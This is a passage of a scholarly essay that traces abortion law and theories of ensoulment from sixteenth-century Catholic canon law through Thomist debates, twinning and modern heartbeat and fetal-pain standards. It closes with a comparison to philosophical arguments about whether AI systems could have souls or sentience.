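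These laws resemble England's Act of 1803 more than its Act of 1837. Abortion before quickening had become a crime, but abortion after the woman had felt the fetus move could still be a more serious one.

Scholars have continued the argument since *Dobbs*. Joanna Grossman and Lawrence Friedman have written an article on how courts have used and misused history in abortion cases, announced in Legal History Blog's *Grossman and Friedman on History* (2025). A post on Balkinization (2025) objects that *Dobbs* lets legislators present new bans as part of a national tradition and so avoid justifying them. Siegel and Mary Ziegler argue in *Abortion's New Criminalization* that today's bans do not return to the past, because the new bans are more lenient than the old laws in some respects and much harsher in others.

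In Cohen Milstein's *Why Dobbs Is No Roadmap for Deciding State Constitutional Abortion Issues* (2026), Dan Small suggests that state courts measure a state's interest in the fetus by the length of its past prison sentences for abortion. By that measure, Kansas in 1859 had far less interest in a fetus before quickening than after it. But a legislature might also have set a low penalty because pregnancy was hard to prove, or because it expected juries to acquit if the sentence was severe. Finnis and George argue that a state could regard the unborn child as a person and still punish abortion less severely than murder, because no other two people depend on each other as a pregnant woman and her child do.

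## The Catholic Church drops the distinction, 1588 to the present

In 1869, a year after Florida passed its ban, the Catholic Church stopped basing its penalty for abortion on whether ensoulment had occurred. Pope Sixtus V had made the same change in 1588, but his law remained fully in force for only three years.

### A severe law and its repeal

Sixtus's decree, known as *Effraenatam* from its opening word, imposed the penalties for homicide on anyone who caused the abortion of a fetus, "whether animated or not animated, whether formed or not formed", as Donceel translates it. It also excommunicated offenders, cutting them off from the sacraments, and required them to apply to Rome for absolution. It heavily penalised contraception too, according to *Roundup*, James Heaney's list of his translations of church documents. Under the older law, as Raymond of Peñafort explained it, a cleric who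 caused an abortion became irregular only if the fetus had a soul, a condition that Sixtus removed.

Sixtus punished early abortion as homicide without claiming that it killed a human being. By listing animated and unanimated fetuses side by side, he accepted that some did not yet have a soul. Priests could read the same view in the Church's official catechism of 1566, which says in a passage on the miracle of Christ's conception that, unlike Christ's, other human bodies cannot receive a human soul until a set time has passed.

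Gregory XIV undid much of Sixtus's law in 1591, largely for practical reasons. According to Donceel, he explained that the severe law had not produced the results Sixtus wanted and that it endangered the salvation of people who could not or would not petition Rome. He thought it more useful, where there was no homicide and no animated fetus, to punish no more strictly than the older church law and civil law did. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Pope Gregory XIV (1535-1591)* adds that he thought Sixtus's law contradicted the theology of ensoulment.

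*Abortion and the Confessional in Counter-Reformation Italy* (Christopoulos, 2012) helps explain why people would not apply to Rome. Italian bishops and popes spent the last three decades of the sixteenth century trying to eliminate abortion through shaming and harsher punishments, but exposing offenders had social consequences they could not manage, so they had to resort to the secrecy of the confessional. An unmarried woman who petitioned Rome presumably risked revealing the pregnancy she had tried to hide.

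Gregory restored the old limit without saying how anyone should apply it. *New History Shows Church's Ambivalence About Abortion*, published by Catholics for Choice, an American group that supports legal abortion, claims that common practice relied on felt quickening because people were often unsure when conception had happened. This is plausible, since a penitent could remember whether she had felt movement. But using quickening instead of a count of days would have changed the result in many cases. For example, a woman who had an abortion at 15 weeks, before feeling any movement, would have avoided excommunication under that practice but incurred it under every traditional count.

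The Church still forbade early abortion under the restored limit. In 1679 Innocent XI condemned the opinion that a woman may have an abortion to avoid death or disgrace if the fetus does not yet have a soul. He also condemned the opinion that no fetus has a rational soul until birth.

### Physicians look for an earlier soul

Thomas Fienus, a professor of medicine at Louvain, stated in the title of his 1620 book that the rational soul enters on the third day. One of his main conclusions was that this soul "shapes and organizes its own body".

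Fienus's argument addressed a gap in Aquinas's account. An embryo starts without organs and acquires them in a regular order, so something must direct the process. On Aquinas's later account, the formative power in the semen was gone once the embryo had a sensitive soul. If organs are still forming after that, the embryo's own soul is an obvious candidate for directing their formation, and it must be present to do so. Fienus still needed to explain why a nutritive or sensitive soul could not do this.

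Paolo Zacchia, a Roman physician and a leading writer on legal medicine, held that the rational soul is present from conception. Donceel quotes an eighteenth-century summary by the abbé Dinouart, which reports Zacchia's view and calls it more probable because the body has all its parts at conception and they only grow larger. That reason may be Dinouart's own rather than Zacchia's. It depends on preformation, the theory that a complete miniature human being exists in the egg or the sperm. If preformation were true, the embryo would meet Aquinas's requirement of a body with organs from the start, because it would already have a tiny brain.

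Several observations seemed to support the theory. The French philosopher Pierre Gassendi described an embryo of twelve days, a third of a Paris inch long and formed from head to toe. That is about nine millimetres, which an embryo reaches five or six weeks after conception, so somebody had probably misdated the pregnancy by about a month. The embryo's real age would then have been close to Aristotle's forty days. Dinouart also described an embryo with a recognisable human head, which "a very respectable and virtuous lady of Turin" had lost seven days after her wedding. A week after conception an embryo is a fraction of a millimetre across and has no head, so if she did lose an embryo, she had conceived it several weeks before the wedding.

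Donceel blames this mistaken biology and the philosophy of Descartes for the decline of delayed ensoulment. Descartes treated soul and body as two complete things, so on his view a soul could be present before the organs formed. His influence may explain the views of later writers, but it cannot explain those of Fienus, whose book appeared seventeen years before Descartes published anything. Fienus's argument that something must organise the body also does not depend on preformation. Preformation weakens the argument, because a preformed body only has to grow and needs nothing to organise it. When C. F. Wolff and others convinced scientists in the eighteenth century that organs develop gradually, they undermined Dinouart's reason but did not settle Fienus's question of what organises the body.

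### Baptism under doubt

Priests had to decide whether to baptise miscarried embryos before the physicians agreed. In 1658 Hieronymus Florentinius argued for baptising them even before the fortieth day. The Congregation of the Index, which censored books, let him publish on condition that he explain that his ideas were speculative, that nobody committed a mortal sin by leaving such an embryo unbaptised, and that he meant only embryos with clear signs of sensation and at least the outline of a human body.

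In 1713 the Holy Office, the Vatican's court for matters of doctrine, issued a general rule that a priest must conditionally baptise a miscarried fetus if there was a reasonable basis for thinking that it had a rational soul, and must not baptise it otherwise. In a conditional baptism, the priest uses words that make the baptism count only if the fetus can receive it. The Holy Office required a positive reason to think that a soul was present even though the rite took only a little water and a few words.

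Alphonsus Liguori (1696–1787), one of the Church's most influential moral theologians, knew that expert opinion by his time favoured the view that the soul arrived at conception or within a few days. But he still wrote that a fetus certainly has no soul before it is formed, and he warned priests against baptising every lump of flesh that lacked organs.

Donceel also cites the Roman Ritual, the priests' service book, as evidence that delayed ensoulment survived. From 1617 until at least 1895, it allowed priests to baptise an emerging limb in a dangerous birth only if the limb showed vital movement. But a priest would also look for movement just to check that the child was still alive, so the rule is weak evidence of when he thought the soul arrived.

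### What Pius IX changed in 1869

In the constitution *Apostolicae Sedis*, Pius IX revised the list of offences that brought automatic excommunication. The new list included procuring an abortion, if the abortion took place, and left out Gregory's condition that the fetus have a soul.

| Law | Abortion before the soul arrives | Abortion after the soul arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Sixtus V, 1588 | Excommunication and the penalties for homicide | The same |
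| Gregory XIV, 1591 | No more than the older canons and civil law imposed | Excommunication |
| Pius IX, 1869 | Excommunication | Excommunication |

In 1869 Pius changed who incurred a penalty. He did not declare that ensouled life begins at conception, although Catholics for Choice describes the change that way. Sixtus had also changed who incurred a penalty, while accepting that some fetuses had no soul. Pius may well have believed in immediate ensoulment, or he may have wanted to spare church courts a question that nobody could answer. The English commissioners of 1837 had similarly wanted to spare juries the question of quickening.

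Delayed ensoulment also remained an acceptable opinion after 1869. In 1914 the Vatican department responsible for studies issued 24 theses as guidelines for teaching philosophy in seminaries. One stated that God can infuse the human soul into a subject that is "sufficiently disposed", and another that a soul requires a body with different parts. A 1923 Paris edition of the 1566 catechism still contained the passage about the set time. In 1951 the Dominican H. M. Hering surveyed a century of Catholic writing and found that delayed ensoulment still had strong defenders, more among philosophers than among moralists and canon lawyers.

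Canon law meanwhile continued to reduce the number of cases in which clergy had to ask whether a fetus had a soul. Under the 1917 *Code of Canon Law*, a man who procured the abortion of any human fetus became irregular, so a bishop no longer had to ask what Innocent III had asked about the Carthusian's companion. The Code also instructed priests to baptise every living miscarried fetus, whatever its age, and to baptise conditionally if they were unsure it was alive.

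### The argument from risk

The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1974) condemns abortion from conception but leaves open when the soul arrives. The Congregation, the successor to the Holy Office, acknowledged in a footnote that tradition was not unanimous. Some writers placed the soul's arrival at the first instant, and others thought it could not come before the embryo implants in the womb. The Congregation added that science could not settle the question, because the immortal soul is outside its field.

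The Congregation gave two reasons why its condemnation did not depend on when the soul arrives. Even if the soul arrives late, a human life is already preparing for it. And if the soul is only probably present, anyone who destroys the embryo accepts the risk of killing a man. The main text concludes that "it is objectively a grave sin to dare to risk murder". Pope John Paul II repeated the second argument in *Evangelium Vitae* (1995), writing that the mere probability that a human person is present is enough to justify prohibiting the killing of an embryo.

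Catholic moralists have long illustrated the principle with a hunter who must not shoot at something moving in a thicket if he cannot tell whether it is a deer or a man. Unlike Sylvester Prierias's rule for confessors, this principle applies before a person acts.

The argument's force depends on how likely it must be that a soul is present. In Catholic moral theology, an opinion is "probable" if serious reasons or respected authorities support it, even if it is less likely than the alternative. The Congregation adds that "one can never prove the contrary". This is true but does not help much, because nobody can prove that an unfertilised egg lacks a soul either, and nobody treats menstruation as a possible death. The argument needs some positive reason to think a soul is present, as the Holy Office required for baptism in 1713. The Congregation has a fair case here, because a fertilised egg,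 unlike an unfertilised one, is a living human organism, and many able philosophers have argued that it has a rational soul.

Donceel wrote that he was certain there is no human soul in the first few weeks. If his certainty was justified, the argument does not apply to those weeks, just as a hunter may shoot if he knows that the thicket holds a deer. But he knew that competent scholars who shared his principles disagreed, and that should have made him less sure.

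The hunter can also go home without shooting and lose only a meal, but in John of Naples's case the woman would die if the doctor did nothing. Suppose the doctor thinks there is one chance in ten that a four-week-old embryo has a soul, and he is sure that the woman and the embryo will both die unless he ends the pregnancy. If he compares only the likely deaths, he should end it. The Congregation recognised that the mother's life may be at stake but held that even this gave no one the right to dispose of another's life.

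So the absolute prohibition depends not only on risk but also on extending the rule that one may never directly kill an innocent person to a being who may not be a person. People accept small risks of killing innocent people whenever they drive. A defender of the Congregation can answer that a driver does not aim at anyone, while an abortion is directed at the embryo. That is a good reason to demand a stronger justification for abortion than for driving, but it does not show that no justification could be strong enough when the chance of a soul is low.

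Critics also point to embryos that die naturally. Karl Rahner, a German Jesuit theologian, asked whether moralists could still believe that half of all human beings, each with an immortal soul, die before they reach the womb's lining. Donceel thought one half might be too high. Henry de Dorlodot, a Belgian priest, had argued that if every fertilised egg may have a soul, the absurd result is that Catholics ought to baptise the menstrual blood of any woman who has recently had sex with her husband. *The Human Status of the Preembryo* (1994), a record of a panel of Catholic theologians, includes this "wastage" among the concerns that led scholars to doubt that an early embryo is a person.

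Natural deaths are weak evidence on that point. In many past societies a large share of children died before the age of five, and their deaths did not show that they lacked souls. Dorlodot's example is a bigger problem for the argument from risk, because it raises the question of whether people who forbid abortion because a soul may be present would act on that possibility in other cases. They can answer that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to baptise, but Catholic teaching also treated baptism as important.

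The Congregation's other reason relies on an observable fact rather than on probability. An English translation of the *Declaration on Procured Abortion* (1975), printed in the Linacre Quarterly, calls the life present before the soul "incipient human life, biologically detectable". But Aquinas also recognised a living embryo without a rational soul, and he ranked its destruction below homicide. This reason can therefore support judging early abortion gravely wrong, but not calling it murder.

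### Brain or genome

Modern followers of Aquinas agree with him that a rational soul can exist only in a body suited to it, but they disagree about what makes a body suitable.

Donceel, a Jesuit philosopher writing in 1970, held that a human soul could not be present before the senses, the nervous system and the brain, especially its outer layer, the cortex. Like Aquinas, he held that thought depends on powers that need organs. He compared the soul to the shape of a statue, which cannot exist before the statue does.

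He did not think that having human genes was enough to make something a person. A donor's heart kept alive outside the body has human chromosomes in every cell, but nobody thinks the heart is a person. A hydatidiform mole, an abnormal growth of placental tissue with no embryo, also has human genes and a genetic makeup of its own. He thought the embryo's ability to develop into an adult was not enough either. When an embryo has only a few cells, each cell might develop into an adult if separated from the rest, and he doubted that anyone would count each one as a person.

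He did not date the soul's arrival, though he was sure it came after the first several weeks. In a footnote he allowed that quickening "might be a useful criterion" if it meant the start of movement and feeling. But he thought it would show only that the sensitive soul had arrived, and that the rational soul would come some time later. He also cited Dorlodot's estimate that the brain becomes recognisably human towards the end of the third month after conception.

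Eberl (2005), in *Aquinas's Account of Human Embryogenesis and Recent Interpretations*, answers that this confuses two kinds of ability. Eberl can speak Spanish whenever he likes because he has learned it. Before that, he had only a natural capacity to learn it. He argues that a rational soul requires only this second kind of ability, and that an embryo has it because it can develop a working brain from its own resources. A sperm or an unfertilised egg lacks it because something else has to change it first.

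The last step depends on modern biology. Eberl points out that DNA, unlike Aquinas's formative power, guides development from inside the embryo, and he concludes that Aquinas would now place ensoulment at the completion of fertilisation. Haldane and Lee reach a similar conclusion. They read Aquinas as requiring only the beginnings of the organs, which they find in the fertilised egg. The philosopher Stephen Heaney also uses Aquinas's principles to defend ensoulment at conception. Their side of the dispute has revived Fienus's question about what organises the body, but answers it with the genome instead of a soul that arrives on the third day.

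Eberl can answer the cases of the heart and the mole, since neither can develop into a body that thinks, whatever care it receives. He has more trouble with a sentence he quotes from Aquinas, which rules out a soul "before the body has organs in any way whatever", because a fertilised egg has no heart, nerves or brain. Haldane and Lee could reply that "in any way whatever" allows for the mere beginnings of organs, but then the word "organs" has to cover genetic instructions for making them.

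Donceel's position has a similar difficulty. He accepted that sleeping and very senile people still have a rational soul, because they have the organs for thought even when they are not thinking. A newborn has a cortex but cannot yet reason with it. If an immature cortex is enough for a rational soul, he needs to explain why an embryo that is about to grow a cortex does not have a rational soul too. His best answer is to compare the embryo to a block of marble, which does not have a statue's shape, however certain it is that the sculptor will finish. His opponents reply that an embryo, unlike marble, develops on its own.

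### Twins

Identical twins begin as one fertilised egg, which splits into two embryos, usually in the first week and hardly ever after the second. Donceel argued that this is hard to reconcile with a soul at conception, because one human person does not split into two. The Dutch theologian Piet Schoonenberg wrote that an individual is something undivided in itself, and that an embryo that can still become two people does not yet fit that description.

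Suppose an egg fertilised on 1 March splits on 6 March, and the twins Anna and Beth are born in November. If the embryo was already a person on 2 March, that person was Anna, Beth, or a third person who ceased to exist when the embryo split. The two halves may be exactly alike, so nothing about them could show which answer is right.

Defenders of immediate ensoulment reply that a thing can be one individual even if it can later become two. A flatworm is a single animal until somebody cuts it in half, and then there are two. Aquinas knew of creatures that survive being cut up, and he held that they have one soul in fact and several potentially. But he did not think this applied to human souls, which God creates individually. A Thomist must therefore add that when the embryo splits, God creates one new soul if the first child survives, or two if she does not. Neither account is contradictory,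 but an observer might have no way to tell whether one new person had come into existence, or two had and the first child had died.

Someone who believes in delayed ensoulment doesn't face this puzzle, because they think the early embryo lives like a plant, and gardeners routinely divide one plant into two.

If the argument from twinning succeeds, it rules out a soul only while the embryo can still split, which is about the first two weeks. That period ends long before there is a working brain, so the argument does not lead to Donceel's date. Several Catholic theologians settled on a date close to two weeks. Tauer (1984) reports in *The Tradition of Probabilism and the Moral Status of the Early Embryo* that Richard McCormick did not recognise an "individual human life" in the first two weeks, and that Charles Curran put the start of "truly human life" at two to three weeks. In *Reflections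 on the Moral Status of the Pre-Embryo*, Shannon and Wolter (1990) reviewed the new biology to find out how much moral weight an early embryo can be given. They wrote as Catholics who accepted that every human life deserves respect from conception.

### How biology moved the date

Writers moved the date of ensoulment several times in response to biological discoveries, sometimes earlier and sometimes later. The direction depended on which physical fact a writer took to show that a body could have a rational soul.

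| Fact taken to show the soul | Biology assumed | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Organs that serve thought | Organs form gradually (Aquinas) | Weeks after conception |
| Organs that serve thought | Organs exist in miniature from the start (preformation) | Conception |
| Organs that serve thought | The cortex forms late (Donceel) | After the first several weeks |
| A power in the embryo to build those organs | DNA guides development from within (Eberl) | Conception |
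| A body that can no longer become two | Twinning stops at about two weeks | About two weeks |

Twenty days after fertilisation, an embryo has its own genome, has almost certainly lost the ability to split, and has no working brain. Donceel, Eberl and McCormick could all accept that description. Eberl would say that a human being with a rational soul has existed for nearly three weeks, McCormick could say that an individual human life has recently begun, and Donceel would deny that there is a human person yet. A more detailed scan would not bring them closer to agreement, because they do not disagree about the biology.

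## Later tests: heartbeat, fetal sentience and artificial minds

In *State Laws Restricting or Prohibiting Abortion*, a survey for Congress, Deal (2026) found that fifteen American states have passed heartbeat or six-week laws, most of which ban nearly all abortions from about the sixth week of pregnancy. The usual trigger is cardiac activity in the embryo. Early stethoscopes seldom picked up a fetal heartbeat much before quickening, but vaginal ultrasound can detect cardiac activity at six weeks, about thirteen weeks before the average woman feels movement.

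### What a heartbeat is supposed to show

South Carolina's statute defines a fetal heartbeat as "cardiac activity, or the steady and repetitive rhythmic contraction of the fetal heart", inside the sac that surrounds the early embryo. The abortion provider Planned Parenthood argued that a heartbeat in this sense could not occur until the heart had four chambers, after about nine weeks, while the state argued that it occurred at six. In *Planned Parenthood South Atlantic v. State of South Carolina* (2025), the South Carolina Supreme Court found the definition ambiguous because doctors disagree about what its terms mean, and decided for the state. The judges relied heavily on how legislators and Planned Parenthood had described the law. Legislators had called it a six-week ban at least sixty times in one session and had never mentioned nine weeks. According to the state, Planned Parenthood had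 used the phrase more than 300 times in its own court papers.

Planned Parenthood also called the word "heartbeat" a misnomer, because the embryo has no developed cardiovascular system at six weeks and the ultrasound machine produces the sound heard in the examination room. It conceded that some doctors still use the word. Medical experts cited in the Associated Press' *AP EXPLAINER* (2021) said that the heart does not begin to form until at least nine weeks. This overstates the case, since a simple tube is already contracting at six weeks where the heart will be. The objection is stronger against calling the tube a finished heart, though evidence that Planned Parenthood submitted dated the finished heart to ten weeks or later. Both sides described the early signal as electrical impulses, but ultrasound detects the movement of tissue, not electricity. The dispute is over whether to call the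 beating tube a heart. Pasnau disagreed with Haldane and Lee over a similar question about Aquinas, whether the beginnings of an organ are enough for ensoulment.

South Carolina legislators called the heartbeat "a key medical predictor that an unborn child will reach live birth". It does not mark the beginning of the child's life under their statute, which counts an "unborn child" from conception. The court cited a 2004 study of women between six and eight weeks pregnant with no history of repeated miscarriage. Of those whose embryos had a heartbeat, 98 per cent went on to a live birth.

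The judges in *Cooper* valued quickening as proof of present life, whereas South Carolina's finding is a forecast that doctors can check by counting births. But an accurate forecast does not explain why protection should start that week. An embryo that will show cardiac activity on Thursday already has much the same prospects on Tuesday, although nobody can detect them yet.

Three South Carolina senators gave another reason for drawing the line at a detectable heartbeat. They thought that by then a woman could have known she was pregnant for "a little more than a month" and had ample time to decide. For a scan at six weeks, that figure is too high. Conception was about four weeks earlier, and a test can detect a pregnancy about a week after conception at the earliest, so she could have known for three weeks at most.

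Some supporters go further and argue that since life ends when the heart stops, it must begin with the first heartbeat, according to EBSCO's *Heartbeat bill* (2025). The comparison is weak, because surgeons can stop a patient's heart without killing the patient. Theodric Beck's argument against quickening also applies here, since an embryo of five weeks is growing and not decaying. Scientific American's opinion article *Antiabortion Heartbeat Bills Are neither Morally nor Legally Sound* objects that a beating heart is neither necessary nor sufficient for the start of life.

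Other supporters believe that life begins earlier and accept the heartbeat as a compromise. A brief published by Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative Christian legal group, defends Georgia's law by arguing that life begins at fertilisation and that technology can detect a heartbeat at six weeks. WyoFile's *Heartbeat bill emerges to restrict abortion in wake of Supreme Court's decision* (2026) reports that Chip Neiman, the speaker of Wyoming's House of Representatives, told senators that his bill would not protect life from its inception, "which I would love to see happen", but would "provide a line". Neiman chose the heartbeat because it was the protection he thought he could get, though he believes the life he wants to protect begins weeks earlier.

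Tennessee's legislators seem to have thought the same way. They banned abortion at six weeks and again at ten later stages up to 24 weeks, presumably so that if a court struck down one limit, the next would still apply.

### Which heartbeat laws apply now

In April 2026, thirteen states were enforcing abortion bans at every stage of pregnancy and four at six weeks or at cardiac activity, according to the Associated Press's *Wyoming judge blocks law that bans all but earliest abortions* (2026). Several states with total bans also keep a heartbeat law, but it makes little difference to when a doctor may perform an abortion.

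| State | Law | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Georgia, Iowa, South Carolina | Ban at six weeks or cardiac activity | In force in April |
| Wyoming | Ban once cardiac activity is detectable | A judge blocked it in April; abortion is legal until viability |
| Texas | Ban at cardiac activity, which private citizens enforce | Still in place alongside a total ban |
| Arkansas | Ban once there is both cardiac activity and a pregnancy of 12 weeks | Still in place alongside a total ban |
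| Ohio | Ban at cardiac activity | Blocked |

Wyoming passed its heartbeat law in March 2026, two months after the state's supreme court struck down broader abortion bans for violating a constitutional right to make healthcare decisions. The law included a substitute limit at viability, when a fetus could survive outside the womb, in case a court blocked the heartbeat test. The governor certified on 1 May that this limit was in effect.

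In Texas, anyone may sue a person who helps with a prohibited abortion and collect at least $10,000 if they win. The state's supreme court dismissed a five-year-old challenge to the law in November 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional (HPPR, *State Supreme Court dismisses case related to Texas Heartbeat Act*, 2026).

Ohio voters approved a constitutional amendment protecting abortion in 2023, and a judge then permanently blocked the state's six-week ban. On 29 October 2026 he struck down the rest of the law, including a duty to report tests that detect cardiac activity, according to WOWO's *Ohio Judge Strikes Down More Provisions*.

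### When could a fetus feel pain?

In the *Politics*, Aristotle set the limit for abortion at the start of sensation, but he gave no test for it. Researchers now study brain development for signs of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They largely agree on when the relevant structures appear, but not on which of them pain requires.

| What pain is held to need | Approximate week of pregnancy |
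|---|---|
| Fibres from the thalamus to the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex | From 12 |
| Fibres from the thalamus to the cortex | 24 |
| Fibres to the cortex that demonstrably work | 29 to 30 |

The later dates assume that pain requires the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Signals from the body reach the cortex through a relay called the thalamus, and the fibres connecting the two are in place at about 24 weeks. *Fetal Pain* (2005), a review by Susan Lee and colleagues, chose a later date because recordings from premature babies suggested that this pathway does not work until 29 or 30 weeks. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists concluded in 2022 that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks.

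Stuart Derbyshire, a psychologist, had long argued that fetuses cannot feel pain. He changed his position in *Reconsidering Fetal Pain* (2020), written with John Bockmann, who disagrees with him about the morality of abortion. They point to patients who still feel pain after damage to parts of the cortex once thought essential for it. They also note that fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate from about 12 weeks. They conclude that neuroscience cannot rule out pain before 24 weeks and that a fetus might feel a simple, unreflective kind of pain from as early as 12 weeks.

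The patients are imperfect evidence, because an adult who loses part of the cortex has a brain that developed with it, while a 12-week fetus has never had a working cortex. Fibres that reach the subplate could carry a signal there, but that doesn't show that the fetus feels anything. The later dates have a similar weakness, since they are based on when signals can reach the cortex, on the assumption that pain has to occur there. Both sides could therefore accept the same brain scan and still disagree about whether an abortion at 15 weeks could cause pain. It could if Derbyshire and Bockmann are right, but not if the cortex is necessary.

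A fetus may pull away from a needle, but this is weak evidence that it feels pain, because the spinal cord can produce the movement on its own. People who have lost all feeling in their legs after a spinal cord injury may still pull a leg away from something sharp. The evidence remains weak even if Derbyshire and Bockmann are right that pain does not require the cortex.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids choosing a single date. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and enough is known to design precautions. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026), a review essay that covers the book, reports that he includes human fetuses from the start of the second trimester, at about 13 weeks. Birch opens the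 book with a missed case, in the sense used earlier for quickening. Kate Bainbridge's doctors kept a breathing tube in her for months without sedation because they wrongly thought she was unconscious.

Birch's rule resembles the Catholic argument from risk, but it asks only for precautions in proportion to the risk. A doctor might satisfy it by giving a fetus pain relief during a late abortion. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that caution alone does not determine which mistake to avoid, because a person can be as cautious about restricting liberty as about causing pain. Their example is fishing, but the objection is at least as strong for abortion, where a precaution may restrict what a woman can do with her own body.

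### Could a machine have a soul?

In *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*, Brian Cutter, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, asks when a computer would have a soul. He assumes for the sake of argument that substance dualism is true of humans, meaning that each of us has an immaterial soul on which thought and consciousness depend. He also assumes that engineers will eventually build an AI that does almost any task as well as a typical person and whose internal organisation resembles a human brain's, perhaps only abstractly. On those assumptions, he argues, we should have at least a "middling" credence, which he puts at more than about one in four, that some future AI systems will have souls.

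His first argument is an analogy with aliens. Suppose we meet creatures made of green goo who use language, make art and have governments, and whose nervous systems process information roughly as ours do. If humans have souls, it would be unreasonable to dismiss the idea that these creatures have them too. Like the aliens, the AI resembles us in behaviour and organisation but is made of different material. To treat the AI differently from the aliens, a dualist needs to identify a property that a soul requires and that humans and aliens have but the AI lacks.

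Cutter considers several candidates for such a property:

- One is life. He replies that an AI might copy itself, regulate itself and take in energy. If being alive is partly a matter of where people draw the line, he adds, it is an unlikely condition for having a soul, which presumably is not.
- Another is a natural origin. He imagines scientists who assemble a human embryo molecule by molecule and then gestate it. He thinks it would very plausibly receive a soul, and tells readers who accept delayed ensoulment to imagine a later fetus instead.
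- A third is freedom from purely physical control. If souls move bodies, then brains sometimes do things that physics alone would not predict. But nobody has observed this in a human brain, so its absence cannot yet be held against a machine.

His second argument resembles Aquinas's principle that a soul needs suitable matter, though Cutter does not adopt Aquinas's theory. He conjectures that a physical system has a soul whenever it is fit to work with one. A human brain supplies detailed sensory information, stores memories and can express a complicated mental life in behaviour, while a rock can do none of this. Because Cutter looks for these functions rather than for organs, as Aquinas did, a computer might also qualify. He admits that the conjecture is speculative and that a computer whose behaviour is effectively determined in advance might be unfit for a soul with free choice.

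He suggests one possible test, in which engineers run the same program on two computers that start in the same physical state and receive the same inputs. If a soul brings free will, the outputs might sometimes differ. If someone thinks the machines are as likely as not to have souls, and that machines with souls would have an even chance of producing different outputs, then matching outputs would lower the probability of a soul from a half to a third. Different outputs would raise it to certainty if soulless computers could never differ, but nobody could be sure of that in practice, since a hardware fault might also make them diverge.

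Copying a program would raise a version of the puzzle about twins. Cutter imagines an AI copied many times, or moved to new hardware. Asking which copy is the original may be an empty question, like asking whether a rebuilt watch is the same watch, unless the AI has a soul. In that case the question has an answer, though possibly one that nobody can discover.

### Behaviour that a machine can copy

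Cutter relies on how a machine is organised as well as on what it does. John Danaher, a legal philosopher, argues in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2020) that behaviour is enough. He proposes that if a robot behaves roughly like a being that people already agree has significant moral status, they should give the robot the same status. He allows that consciousness may be what ultimately matters, but argues that people cannot observe one another's experiences, so they rely on behaviour as evidence and have no good reason to demand more from a robot. Danaher uses behaviour much as the court in *Cooper* used quickening, as the best proof available.

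Birch objects that an AI trained on human text can reproduce the signs of sentience without being sentient. It has learned from many descriptions of pain, fear and pleasure, and its training favours the words a person would use, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. The objection is most serious for Danaher, who considers such signs sufficient evidence.

It also weakens Cutter's analogy. Cutter argues that an artificial origin would not prevent a machine from having a soul, but the origin of a behaviour can still affect what it is evidence of. If aliens who had never met us talked about their inner lives, a good explanation would be that they had them. When a language model does so, its training offers another explanation. Cutter can reply that his machine also has a brain-like internal organisation, but then much of his argument depends on that organisation,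 and the conversation matters less.

The Talmud, the central collection of Jewish law and commentary, contains a much older test by conversation. A sage named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, takes this as a test for a human soul, or in modern terms, human-level consciousness. Navon points out that silence alone could not have been enough, because killing a person who cannot speak is murder. He suggests that Rabbi Zeira either could somehow detect the potential for speech or already knew that his friends had made the man.

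Navon agrees that conversation is no longer an adequate test now that AI systems talk so well. He would apply the Jewish legal principle that doubt about a biblical command calls for strictness, so people would have to treat an AI as a full person if there was reasonable doubt about whether it had human-level consciousness. But he warns that treating mindless machines as persons could lead people to neglect or even sacrifice human beings. The rule therefore depends on what counts as reasonable doubt, and fluent speech alone cannot settle whether a doubt is reasonable if training explains the fluency.

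### Looking inside the machine

Birch prefers to look for computational markers, features of how a system processes information that a theory of consciousness treats as important. One theory requires a global workspace, which makes selected information available to many processes at once. Another requires perceptual monitoring, in which a system tracks how reliable its perceptions are. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Birch would count an AI with such markers as a sentience candidate.

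Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues develop a similar approach in *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems* (2025). They take indicators from several scientific theories and propose checking a system's design against each, without first deciding which theory is right. An AI that met more of the indicators would be a stronger candidate for consciousness. Because the method examines how the system works, a fluent description of pain would not be enough to meet them.

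The markers matter only if the theories behind them are at least roughly right. The approach also depends on computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. If consciousness requires living tissue, a computer could have a global workspace and still feel nothing. Drawing the list from several theories gives some protection against an error in one of them, but little against a mistake they all share.

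Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find the same difficulty in Birch's evidence about animals. He gives weight to behaviour that trades off harms against benefits, such as a hermit crab's willingness to endure electric shocks to keep a good shell. They reply that a chess program also weighs the loss of a bishop against control of the board, and that people adjust their balance while walking without being conscious of it. Birch dismisses claims that plants are sentient as speculative but accepts theories that locate sentience in the midbrain. The reviewers doubt he has a clear standard for treating the two differently.

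### Where the comparison with quickening fails

No author discussed here seems to compare tests for AI minds with quickening. Cutter comes closest, mentioning delayed ensoulment and noting that a moral-risk argument for protecting AI resembles one against abortion. Birch considers fetuses and AI within the same precautionary framework, but as two uncertain cases today, without comparing either to the old legal rule.

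The comparison fails in an important way because a fetus's movement, though it may be a reflex, is not a learned imitation of the evidence a court wants. Sending matrons to examine a condemned woman, who could falsely claim to have felt movement, was a little like Birch's decision to look past what an AI writes. But the matrons could learn from other pregnancies what to look for, whereas engineers have no AI already known to be sentient on which to check their markers.

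A fetus that survives normally becomes a child who can feel and eventually speak, so the dispute over fetal sentience is about when the capacity to feel begins. It is unclear whether an AI will ever have that capacity. The birth of Mary Wright's daughter proved the matrons wrong, but nobody knows of an event that would settle the question for a machine in the same way.
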